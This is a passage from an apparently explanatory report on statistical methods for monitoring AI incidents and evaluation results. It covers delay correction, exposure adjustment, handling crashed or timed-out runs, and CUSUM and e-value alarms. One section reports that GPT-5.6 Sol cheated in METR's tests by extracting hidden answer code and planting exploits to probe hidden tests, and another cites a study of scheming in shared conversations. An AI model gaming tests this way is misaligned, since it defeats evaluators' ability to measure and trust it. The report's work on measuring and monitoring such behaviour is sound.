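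Mack's two examples show that the estimate for the newest period can be much less certain than the total. In a fairly regular triangle, the standard error was 13% of the total reserve and 29% of the reserve for the latest year. In a less regular triangle, for mortgage guarantees, the figures were 26% and 133%. Claims in that business develop so slowly that the first year's payments had to be multiplied by more than 120 to estimate the final total. Mack derived a similar error formula for the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method in a 2008 paper.

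Mack's formula probably understates the uncertainty in the April estimate for the invented triangle. It estimates σ² from only two or three ratios per step, and here those ratios happen to be very similar (1.60, 1.50 and 1.55 for the first step). With counts this small, chance alone would normally make them vary much more. The resulting standard error is only 1.2 incidents, so the 95% interval would run from about 25 to 30, which excludes the earlier average of 21.6 and would make the rise look real.

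If the reports follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error is about 6 and the interval runs from roughly 15 to 40. This calculation and Mack's both start from the same estimate of 27.5. *Mack's estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound Poisson setting* points out that a Poisson model gives the same chain-ladder forecast but is inconsistent with Mack's assumptions. The paper's title also indicates that his formula is best suited to large portfolios. An insurer with thousands of claims can rely on it more than a developer with 14 incidents, who is safer using the Poisson error.

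Both standard errors measure how far the estimate might be from April's eventual count, not whether the underlying risk has changed. Even if the developer knew that April would end with 27 incidents, that would not show that the risk had changed, because an ordinary month with an expected count of 21.6 would have at least 27 incidents about 15% of the time.

Mack also warned that his formula doesn't cover the possibility that the model is wrong, or that future claims will develop differently from past ones. The best protection against that is back-testing: hiding the latest data, predicting them from the rest and comparing the prediction with what happened. At the end of March, the developer's triangle would have given factors of 34 / 22 ≈ 1.545 and 19 / 16 ≈ 1.188. The predictions and results for April would have been:

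| Month of incident | New reports expected in April | New reports received |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3.4 | 4 |
| March | 6.0 | 6 |

This is a good match, but ten reports are too few to prove much. The developer should repeat the comparison every month. For May, the triangle predicts about 7.6 further reports for April, 3.5 for March and 1.2 for February, or 12 in total. If 25 arrived instead, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Either people would be reporting old incidents at a different speed, or the number of early reports would have been a poor predictor of the number of incidents.

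### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists call the same kind of correction nowcasting. During an outbreak they need to know how many people are ill now, but laboratories and doctors send in their reports days or weeks late. In its simplest form, a nowcast is

estimated cases = cases reported so far / share of reports expected to have arrived

For April this is 14 / 0.51 ≈ 27.5, the same as chain-ladder. The two methods differ mainly by convention. Actuaries usually calculate one factor for each month or year of age, while nowcasters often fit a smooth curve to the delays of individual cases.

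Calculating the share from all known incidents can be misleading. The triangle contains 73 known incidents, of which 47 (64%) were confirmed in the month they happened. Dividing April's 14 incidents by this share gives 21.7, which would make April look like an ordinary month.

The 64% is too high because the slow reports for March and April haven't arrived yet, so their delays are missing from the data. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it means recent data always contain too large a share of short delays. Chain-ladder avoids the problem by comparing counts for the same months at two ages. Anyone fitting a curve to the delays has to correct for the truncation or use only incidents old enough that nearly all their reports have arrived.

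### Dividing by exposure

Even a perfect count of incidents doesn't show whether each use of a model has become riskier. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that raw counts combine how likely people are to report an incident, how much they use AI systems (exposure), and how often that use causes harm.

Suppose that the invented developer also knows how many requests its model received:

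| Month | Estimated incidents | Requests (millions) | Incidents per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20.0 | 100 | 0.200 |
| February | 23.2 | 110 | 0.211 |
| March | 21.6 | 120 | 0.180 |
| April | 27.5 | 140 | 0.196 |

From January to March there were 0.196 incidents per million requests, the same as in April, so growth in use would explain the whole apparent rise. More people would still be hurt, but the developer would look for the cause of the rise in its number of users rather than in the latest version of the model.

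The unit of exposure has to fit the type of harm. If users switch from short questions to agent tasks that take hours, each request gives the model far more chances to cause harm. Incidents per request could then rise while incidents per hour of work stayed the same. For misuse, the relevant exposure might be the number of people who attempt it, which the developer can't observe directly.

Outsiders rarely have even the number of requests. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest combining partial sources, such as census data and surveys, to compare the growth of harm with the growth of exposure. They call a risk "escalating" if both exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is not. If the estimates are too uncertain to show a direction, the risk is "unclassifiable". This category is useful because it keeps analysts from treating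 missing data as good news.

Their case study shows how hard it can be to count harm. They searched the AIID for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the 2025 conversations must come from three entries that summarise many cases, since the other nine describe individual people or safety tests. Neither the sixfold increase in entries nor the increase of at least 5,000-fold in conversations is a believable estimate of how much the risk grew in a year.

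*Scheming in the wild* offers a rough control for how willing people are to report incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X for signs of scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't want. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 from the first month to the last, while the number of posts discussing scheming, which serves as the control, rose by a factor of only 1.7.

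Dividing one by the other leaves about a 2.9-fold increase that greater interest in the subject doesn't explain. Greater use of AI agents could still explain it, because the number of posts about scheming doesn't measure exposure. The increase is therefore good evidence that reported incidents became more common, but not that a typical agent became more likely to scheme.

### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

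*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies all these corrections to two groups of real incidents from the AIID, which contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. One group involves self-driving cars, for which an official record exists, and the other involves deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), for which there is no official record.

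They first raised the counts for recent months to allow for late reports, then adjusted for exposure, and finally, where they thought it necessary, removed the estimated effect of media attention.

| | Self-driving cars | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| Period | July 2014 to February 2025 | March 2017 to September 2025 |
| Reporting delay | Mean of 170 days | Median of 1 day and mean of 17 days (after 2021) |
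| Months corrected for delay | Last 6 | Last 4 |
| Measure of exposure | Miles driven autonomously in California | Popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub |
| Measure of media attention | None | Google searches for "deepfake" |

The two delays are closer than they look, because one is a mean and the other a median. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays for cars implies a median of about 17 days, so a small number of very late reports must account for much of the 170-day mean. The completeness of last month's count depends on the share of reports that arrive within a month, and the mean delay is a poor guide to that share.

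The median delay of one day for deepfakes may also be too short, again because of truncation. Abraham and colleagues note that incidents from before 2019 often entered the database years later, when someone discovered them. If people discover some incidents from 2024 in 2028, the data can't include those delays yet.

The correction multiplied the latest month's deepfake count by up to five. Abraham and colleagues capped the multiplier to avoid absurd results when a month has very few reports, but they acknowledge that the cap will leave recent counts too low if the true delays are longer than they seem.

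For self-driving cars, the researchers could check the result against collision reports. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. If the AI Incident Database (AIID) were a good guide to risk, its incidents should rise and fall with these collisions, but the correlation between the monthly numbers was only 0.123. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. Reporting delay was therefore not the main reason for the mismatch.

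Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once with each source. The sources agreed on 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the agreement that chance leaves open:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from the AIID about the phase in the official record.

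This comparison is slightly unfair to the database. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months. Those months were therefore in a phase that never occurred in the official data, so the two sources could have agreed on at most 46% of months. They also count different incidents, since California's record includes minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, while the AIID includes incidents in other states. With between zero and four incidents a month, a close correlation would be hard to achieve in any case.

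The rise in measured risk after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 is difficult to excuse in this way. Cruise suspended them after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions in the official record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, yet the measure of risk in the AIID data went up, apparently because of the press coverage. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but a useful indicator should have fallen. The rise also casts doubt on the decision not to correct the car data for media attention, which Abraham and colleagues justified by describing such spikes as short-lived.

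For autonomous cars, the raw incident count was flat, but the rate per mile appears to have fallen. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. That rate fell by 0.023 per month, which would add up to about 1.1 over four years, or most of the average rate. But the trend has a p-value of 0.27, so the data are also consistent with no improvement. Abraham and colleagues suggest that an increase in driving explains the number of incidents, rather than more dangerous driving. This is plausible, but 39 incidents are too few to establish it.

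For deepfakes, the researchers had to build a substitute for exposure. They added up the stars (a kind of bookmark) that users had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and let each star lose half its weight every two years. They then fitted a regression:

log(expected incidents) = constant + trend over time + effect of media attention + log(exposure)

They measured excess risk as the amount by which the actual count exceeded the expected one. Using a change-point method, which searches for dates when the level of a series shifts, they dated the main rise to March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Risk then stayed high for 43 months.

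The researchers still found that deepfake incidents had moved to a lasting higher level when they varied their assumptions, but the details are less certain. They link the break in March 2022 to the release of two popular tools, Roop and FaceFusion, although they write in their own list of tools that Roop set off a surge in 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in Google searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% fewer to more than four times as many. It is also unclear how much of this effect the researchers should remove, since people search for deepfakes partly because there have been more incidents.

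The measure of exposure matters even more. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate of any period in a more detailed version of the analysis. After the adjustment, risk was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. A star shows that somebody liked a tool but doesn't show that anyone used it to deceive people. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the star count had just outgrown the incident count.

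Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical corrections alone can't determine how a risk is developing, and that experts should judge this using the corrected data as one input. To illustrate, they read the AIID's reports on cars and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's arrival and Cruise's exit. This example supports the idea that context helps but doesn't test it, because no independent panel made the judgements without knowing what had happened.

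### What delay correction cannot repair

Chain-ladder estimates only how many incidents people will eventually report, so its total excludes those that nobody ever reports. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the AI incidents in the media reach the AIID, almost all of them from reports in English. The paper also found that the number of reports attached to an incident often depends on how long a single prolific volunteer kept looking. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world.

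Missing incidents distort a comparison over time less if the share that goes unreported stays the same. If people report one incident in five, the count is far too low, but it will still double when incidents double. If the share reported then rises from 20% to 25%, the count goes up by a quarter without any change in risk. A news story, a new "report" button or a lawsuit could easily cause such a rise in reporting.

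Changes in the reporting delay are just as misleading. Suppose that in April the developer introduced a program that searches its logs every night, and this raised the share of a month's incidents found before the month ends from 51% to 65%. The 14 incidents found in April would then imply an ultimate count of 14 / 0.65 ≈ 21.5, almost exactly the average of the earlier months. Chain-ladder's estimate of 27.5 would be too high, and the apparent rise would be due entirely to faster detection.

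A change of this kind affects a whole diagonal of the triangle, because each diagonal holds the reports that arrived in one calendar month. In April, for example, the developer received 1 new report for January, 4 for February, 6 for March and 14 for April. If the staff who confirm incidents had been on holiday, all four numbers would have been low. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997), a longer treatment of Mack's approach, includes a test for such calendar effects. With four months of data the test would have very little power, so the developer would do better to record every change in how it finds and confirms incidents. After a major change, it should calculate new factors from later months only, and its estimates will be rough until enough of those months have passed.

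These problems are probably worse for AI than for insurance. Policyholders report accidents because they want to be paid, and insurers sell similar policies for years. People harmed by an AI system may gain nothing by reporting the harm, and may not know that an AI system was involved. Developers replace their models every few months and often change their monitoring at the same time. The main assumption of chain-ladder is therefore less likely to hold for AI incidents than for insurance claims. Regulators haven't settled on an alternative. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's rules require some developers to monitor their systems after release but don't specify how to analyse the data.

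A developer can avoid part of the problem by also drawing a random sample of conversations each month and checking them all for incidents with the same procedure. The sample would have no reporting delay, include incidents that no user complained about, and have a known exposure. It would work poorly for rare harms. At 0.2 incidents per million requests, a monthly sample of 10,000 requests would contain an incident only about once in 500 months. For harms that rare, the developer still depends on reports, automated searches of its logs and an estimate of what both have missed.

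## Incomplete results: missing runs, invalid runs and weak elicitation

Test results can also be incomplete in ways that waiting won't fix. When a run crashes, or an agent runs out of time or cheats, the developer has to repeat the run or decide how to count it. Even if the developer scores every run, the results can miss part of what the model can do because the prompts or tools were too poor.

### Crashed runs

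In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, a model succeeds on 30, fails on 58 and crashes on 12 before producing a result. The easiest way to score the test is to drop the crashed runs and divide 30 by 88, which gives 34%. The previous version scored 33%, so the new version seems slightly more capable.

Dropping crashed runs is safe only if the crashes are unrelated to whether the model would have succeeded. A power cut halfway through a shuffled list of tasks usually meets this condition. Running out of memory often doesn't, because hard tasks tend to need more memory.

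Without that condition, the developer can only work out the two extremes, in which all the crashed runs would have failed or all would have succeeded:

lowest possible rate = 30 / 100 = 30%

highest possible rate = (30 + 12) / 100 = 42%

The baseline of 33% lies between them, so the developer can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. It rose if the model would have succeeded on at least four of the 12 crashed tasks, and fell if it would have succeeded on two or fewer. Staff can investigate by reading the logs to see how far each run got.

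The gap between the two extremes equals the share of missing runs, so it would still be 12 points with 10,000 tasks and the same share of crashes. The extremes also leave out noise. The 95% Wilson interval is 22% to 40% for the lower extreme and 33% to 52% for the upper one, so a cautious range for the success rate is 22% to 52%. Crashes in the baseline add more uncertainty. If the baseline's 33% came from 100 tasks, five of which crashed and were counted as failures, the change would be between −8 and +9 points before allowing for noise.

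Information about the crashed tasks can improve the estimate. Suppose that half the tasks were short and half were long:

| Tasks | Succeeded | Failed | Crashed | Success rate of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short | 26 | 22 | 2 | 54% |
| 50 long | 4 | 36 | 10 | 10% |

Giving each half equal weight produces a success rate of 32%, which is now below the baseline. The 34% was too high because most of the crashes happened on long tasks, where the model rarely succeeds. The new estimate still assumes that crashing is unrelated to success among tasks of similar length, but this is a weaker assumption than the one behind the 34%.

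It is better to run the 12 tasks again on the same settings. The developer should repeat every crashed run, up to a fixed number of times, but not ordinary failures. If staff check only the failed runs for technical faults, the reruns can raise the score but never lower it. Repeating 20 of the 58 failures, with a 20% chance of success each time, would add about four points to the score. However, some crashes should count as failures. For example, an agent that fills up its own disk would probably do the same in real use.

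### Runs that reach the time limit

When a two-hour time limit stops an agent that is still working, the developer learns only that the agent would have needed more than two hours to succeed, if it could succeed at all. Statisticians call such a result censored. Counting it as a failure is correct when measuring what the model can do in two hours, but it understates what the model could do for an attacker who can let it run for two days.

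Time limits also have to match when a developer compares two versions. Suppose the old version had two hours per task and solved 28 of 100, while the new one had four hours and solved 34. If seven of the new version's successes came after the two-hour mark, it solved only 27 within the old limit, and the apparent improvement disappears. The developer needs only the time of each success to make this correction. The same method works for limits on the tokens or money an agent may spend.

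If different runs stopped at different times, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, can combine them. Suppose that two of ten runs succeed after one hour. After two hours the developer needs the computers for something else and stops three of the remaining eight. One of the last five succeeds after three hours. At each success, the method looks only at the runs that were still under way:

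share unsolved after three hours = (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5) = 0.64

The estimated success rate within three hours is therefore 36%. Counting the three stopped runs as failures would give 30%, and dropping them would give 43%. A run that ended in a wrong answer stays in the calculation as unsolved. It isn't censored, because more time wouldn't have changed the answer. The method assumes that the stopped runs were as likely to succeed as the others, which is false if staff stop the runs that look stuck.

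### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR (2026) had to decide how to count invalid runs when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

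The model's time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Among tasks of similar length, cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task |
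| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have solved the task honestly, or cheating shows equal ability |

None of these assumptions is convincing. A model may cheat because it cannot solve the task, or because cheating is quicker than solving it. Discarding the runs left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR had to extrapolate from the remaining tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval exceeds the equivalent of five years of full-time work.

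Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers the suite reliable. METR therefore doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

The lowest and highest figures aren't strict bounds either, unlike the 30% and 42% in the example of crashed runs. A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, and METR's earlier checks on Claude Opus 4.6 showed that turning failures on short tasks into successes can shorten the horizon. Undetected cheating would also count as success under all three rules.

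METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Counting cheating as success would have put the model more than 20 times higher. Anyone who chose the rule after seeing the results could report either no progress or a very large increase. Evaluators therefore have to fix the rule for the main result and the definition of cheating beforehand, and apply both to the old and new models. METR used its standard rule and also published the results under the alternatives, so readers could see how much the result depended on the rule.

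Counting cheating as failure can mislead, even if the developer fixed that rule in advance. If a new version has the same abilities as the old one but cheats more often, it will look less capable, and the developer might conclude that the risk had fallen. Tracking the cheating rate as a separate risk indicator would show the increase in cheating. A change in that rate may also come from the test setup, since METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

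METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable as a forecast, but relying on the trend would hide a sudden jump, as the Bornhuetter–Ferguson prior would. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

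METR published a new round of evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new round adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make high estimates less dependent on extrapolation, but testers still need a rule for runs in which the model cheats.

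### Weak elicitation

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't elicit it. The first score is therefore often a lower bound on the model's ability, and it rises when someone finds better prompts, adds tools or lets the model work for longer. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the harness.

Retesting doesn't always produce a gain. When METR replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with a system called Inspect, it measured five models with both on the same tasks:

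| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | With Inspect (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 |

METR compared the scores task by task and found significant differences for only two models, GPT-4o and o3. Both did better with the older software, and METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold suited them slightly better. The increase of a third for Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't significant. When METR repeated the comparison for o3 on its enlarged set of tasks, the horizons were almost equal, at 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

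METR was replacing its software, not trying to raise the scores, so these results don't show how much deliberate elicitation can achieve. But they show that a later score can differ from the first by a third without good evidence of a real gain. Deliberate elicitation can also inflate a score, because a developer who tries ten prompts and reports the best result partly selects for luck. If the ten prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

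Uneven effort also distorts comparisons between versions. Engineers may have spent a year improving the prompts for the old model and a week on those for the new one. The score could then rise only slightly even if the new model is much more capable.

### Adjusting a first score for later gains

A developer could also apply a development factor to a new model's first score, if it knows how much previous models gained after their first tests. The following figures are purely illustrative:

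| Model | First score | Score after a year of better elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 30% |
| Q | 32% | 40% |
| R | 48% | 55% |
| S (new) | 60% | Unknown |

Adding up the columns for the three older models, as in the chain-ladder method, gives a development factor of 125 / 100 = 1.25. We would therefore expect Model S to reach 60% × 1.25 = 75%.

In the table, S's first score is 12 points higher than R's first score. This comparison needs no development factor, provided that the developer put similar effort into both first tests. Comparing S's first score with R's current score of 55% gives a lead of only 5 points, which is misleading because R's score has had a year to grow.

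Scores have a ceiling, whereas insurance claims don't. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a benchmark can distinguish between models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Near the top there is little room left for gains, and the ratios for P, Q and R already fall from 1.5 to 1.25 to 1.15. Other ways of using the same three models give different predictions:

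| Adjustment | Prediction for a first score of 60% | For a first score of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the score by 1.25 | 75% | 119% |
| Add the average gain of 8.3 points | 68% | 103% |
| Multiply the odds of success by 1.48 | 69% | 97% |
| Remove 12.5% of the failures | 65% | 96% |

The last two methods can't give predictions above 100%. In this invented example, removing a fixed share of the failures fits best, because the three older models' failures fell by 12%, 12% and 13%. But three models are far too few to choose a method, and the choice changes the prediction for S by 10 points.

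Multiplying by a development factor also fails when the observed count is zero. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Multiplying that zero by any factor gives zero, so the forecast for later attempts would also be zero.

Actual remeasurements give a rough test of whether past ratios predict the next one. METR has estimates for five models from 2025 on both its old and its enlarged set of tasks, all from before the correction of March 2026:

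| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

The first three models give a development factor of 282 / 236 ≈ 1.19, which predicts 165 minutes for GPT-5. The new estimate was 214, so the adjustment helped but was much too small. Including GPT-5 raises the factor to 1.33, which predicts 383 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The new estimate was 320, so the unadjusted figure of 289 was closer. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, so they would have needed factors well below one.

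This is only a test of the arithmetic, since METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to noise, not to better elicitation. There is reason to expect ratios from elicitation to be less steady. Claims reach an insurer without any effort by the insurer, but a model's score rises only if someone works on it, so the gain depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and which tools have appeared in the meantime. A factor calculated from models that got a month of extra work is a poor guide to the gain for a model that thousands of users will spend a year trying to improve.

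The models with later scores are also a selected group. METR remeasured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and partly because it skipped models that had been far from the frontier. If developers remeasure mainly the models that seemed promising, the average gain will overstate the gain to expect from an ordinary model.

A fixed allowance, such as always adding 10 points to a first score, is cruder but harder to manipulate, because nobody has to choose which past models to include. It will be too small when a new tool produces a large gain. An allowance can also be a judgement. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose the risks it was testing for, so the finding left some room for improvement. It later estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75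 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. This kind of allowance works only if someone checks that each new model is incremental.

Further elicitation is better than either adjustment because it measures the gain on the model in question. The developer can test the model with increasing budgets, and if the score is still rising, the latest score is a lower bound. A score that stops rising is only partly reassuring, because other elicitation methods might still raise it. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra gained only 3.4 points from the last increase in effort but far more from a change of harness.

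Development factors are most useful for making a provisional estimate, with a wide margin, while that work is unfinished. They can also help a developer judge whether the extra work was thorough. If past models typically gained 8 points from a month of elicitation and the new one gained 1, the new model may have little capability left to elicit, or the testers may not have tried as hard.

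## Detecting change over repeated tests

So far, each comparison has involved one new result and one baseline. Once a model is in use, its developer gets new results every day or week and checks each time whether something has changed. Each check can produce a false alarm, so the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of checks.

### Repeated looks at accumulating data

Suppose a developer knows a model's long-run failure rate and the rate hasn't changed. Each week for five weeks, the developer adds an equal batch of new test results and compares all the results so far with the known rate, using an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm over the five weeks is about 14%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but each comparison reuses the earlier results, so no false alarm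 at one comparison makes a false alarm at the next less likely. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 19% with ten comparisons and 25% with twenty.

If the developer keeps repeating the test indefinitely, a false alarm is certain. The estimate becomes more precise as data accumulate, but the test's limits also tighten, and the estimate eventually falls outside them by chance. Staff who watch a chart and investigate whenever it looks bad have the same problem, even if they never calculate a p-value.

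Clinical trials control the false positives from repeated testing by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter significance level at each. Pocock's method uses the same level every time, which is about 1.6% for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets the level at about 0.0005% for the first look and 4.1% for the last, so a trial that runs to its end loses little power. Both methods rely on a planned last look, which a deployed model does not have.

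### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is designed for monitoring without a planned end. Factories have long used such charts to check their products. Xie traces the approach to a 1954 paper by the statistician Page and argues that developers should monitor language models in a similar way.

Suppose that a model normally fails 1% of a certain kind of safety test, and the developer wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 2%. The chart keeps a score that starts at zero and changes after every test:

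after a failure: new score = old score + 0.693

after a pass: new score = old score − 0.0102, or zero if that would be negative

The two numbers are logarithms of likelihood ratios. A failure is twice as likely at a failure rate of 2% as at 1%, which gives ln(2) = 0.693. A pass is slightly less likely, which gives ln(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.0102.

The developer raises an alarm when the score reaches 4. Starting from zero, eight failures within 160 tests are enough, whereas a 1% failure rate would produce fewer than two on average. While the rate stays at 1%, the score tends to fall, so it spends most of its time near zero. At 2%, the score rises on average by

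0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 ≈ 0.0039 per test

and reaching 4 takes roughly 4 / 0.0039 ≈ 1,000 tests. This simple estimate is a little too high because it ignores the floor at zero, which cuts off the score's unlucky falls. A fuller calculation gives an average of about 830.

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of a real rise. These are approximate averages for independent tests:

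| Alarm level | Tests between false alarms at 1% | Tests to detect a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,700 | 580 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 830 |
| 5 | 58,000 | 1,080 |
| 6 | 160,000 | 1,340 |

Raising the level by one point makes false alarms about a third as frequent and adds only about 250 tests to the delay. The best level depends on how fast results come in. With a level of 4 and 1,000 tests a day, the developer would detect the rise within a day on average but would have a false alarm about every 20 days. At the same level with 1,000 tests a month, false alarms would be about 20 months apart, but the rise would typically go unnoticed for most of a month.

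The chart works best for rises at least as large as the one it was designed to detect. If the failure rate rose to 10%, the alarm would come after about 65 tests. If it rose only to 1.2%, the score would still tend to fall, so the alarm would take about 6,000 tests. The chart is also less reliable when failures come in groups, because one new jailbreak that defeats six similar requests in a row would trigger the alarm by itself.

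### E-values and confidence sequences

The same likelihood ratios can give a stronger guarantee against false alarms. Instead of adding logarithms, the developer multiplies the ratios themselves, starting from 1 and without a floor. The running product doubles after each failure and shrinks by a factor of 0.98 / 0.99 after each pass. If the true failure rate is 1%, the average factor is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

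The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Statisticians call it an e-value, a number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

Under Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5% or less, no matter how often the developer checks the results.

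A CUSUM chart with an alarm level of 4 limits false alarms to about one in 20,000 tests, but it is certain to raise one if testing continues long enough.

The stronger guarantee can make detection much slower. If the failure rate is 2% from the start, the product takes roughly 770 tests to reach 20. But if the rate is 1% for the first 10,000 tests, the product shrinks to almost nothing, and after the rate rises to 2%, it takes about 8,700 more tests to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this delay because its score can't fall below zero.

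The developer can reduce the delay by starting a new e-value every 1,000 tests and dividing the initial dollar among them in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. The eleventh e-value, which starts just as the rate rises, gets a share of 1/132. It brings the total to 20 about 2,000 tests later, which is still more than twice CUSUM's delay. CUSUM is usually the better choice for routine monitoring, where staff can check an alarm with little effort. E-values make more sense if a single false alarm would have serious consequences.

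Confidence sequences apply the same idea to estimating a range for the failure rate. At each look, the developer calculates an e-value for the evidence against each possible rate and includes in the range every rate whose e-value is below 20. As long as the true rate stays constant, there is at least a 95% chance that the range contains it at every look. An ordinary 95% interval provides this guarantee for only a single look.

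One simple confidence sequence compares each candidate rate with an equal mixture of all possible rates. For version A's 24 compliant answers in 400 requests, it gives a range of 2.6% to 11.2%, while the Wilson interval is 4.1% to 8.8%. The confidence sequence's range is almost twice as wide, but it remains valid even if the developer recalculates it after every request.

### Looking back over a finished series

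Retrospective change-point methods search a completed data series for the date on which a rate most likely changed. Abraham and colleagues used one to date the main rise in deepfake risk to March 2022. These methods can use all the data collected after the change, whereas CUSUM raises an alarm based only on the data available so far.

In the simplest version, the analyst splits the series at every possible date and measures how much better two separate rates fit the data than a single one. Suppose a model fails 10 of its first 1,000 tests and 20 of its next 1,000. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from splitting the series in the middle is about 3.4. If the analyst tested only that date because the developer had replaced the model then, this statistic would need to exceed 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level. If the analyst instead searched all dates except those in the first and last 15%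 of the series, the largest statistic would need to exceed about 8.7.

A developer that logs the date of every change to its model and product can detect smaller effects, because it can test those dates instead of searching all possible dates. The search is most useful after an alarm, when staff want to know which change caused the problem. If the developer repeats the search every week to find new changes, those repeated looks make the limit of 8.7 invalid.

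### Monitoring models in use

Both CUSUM and e-values require the developer to know which answers were failures. After release, nobody labels most of a model's answers, so developers have to rely on indirect signals.

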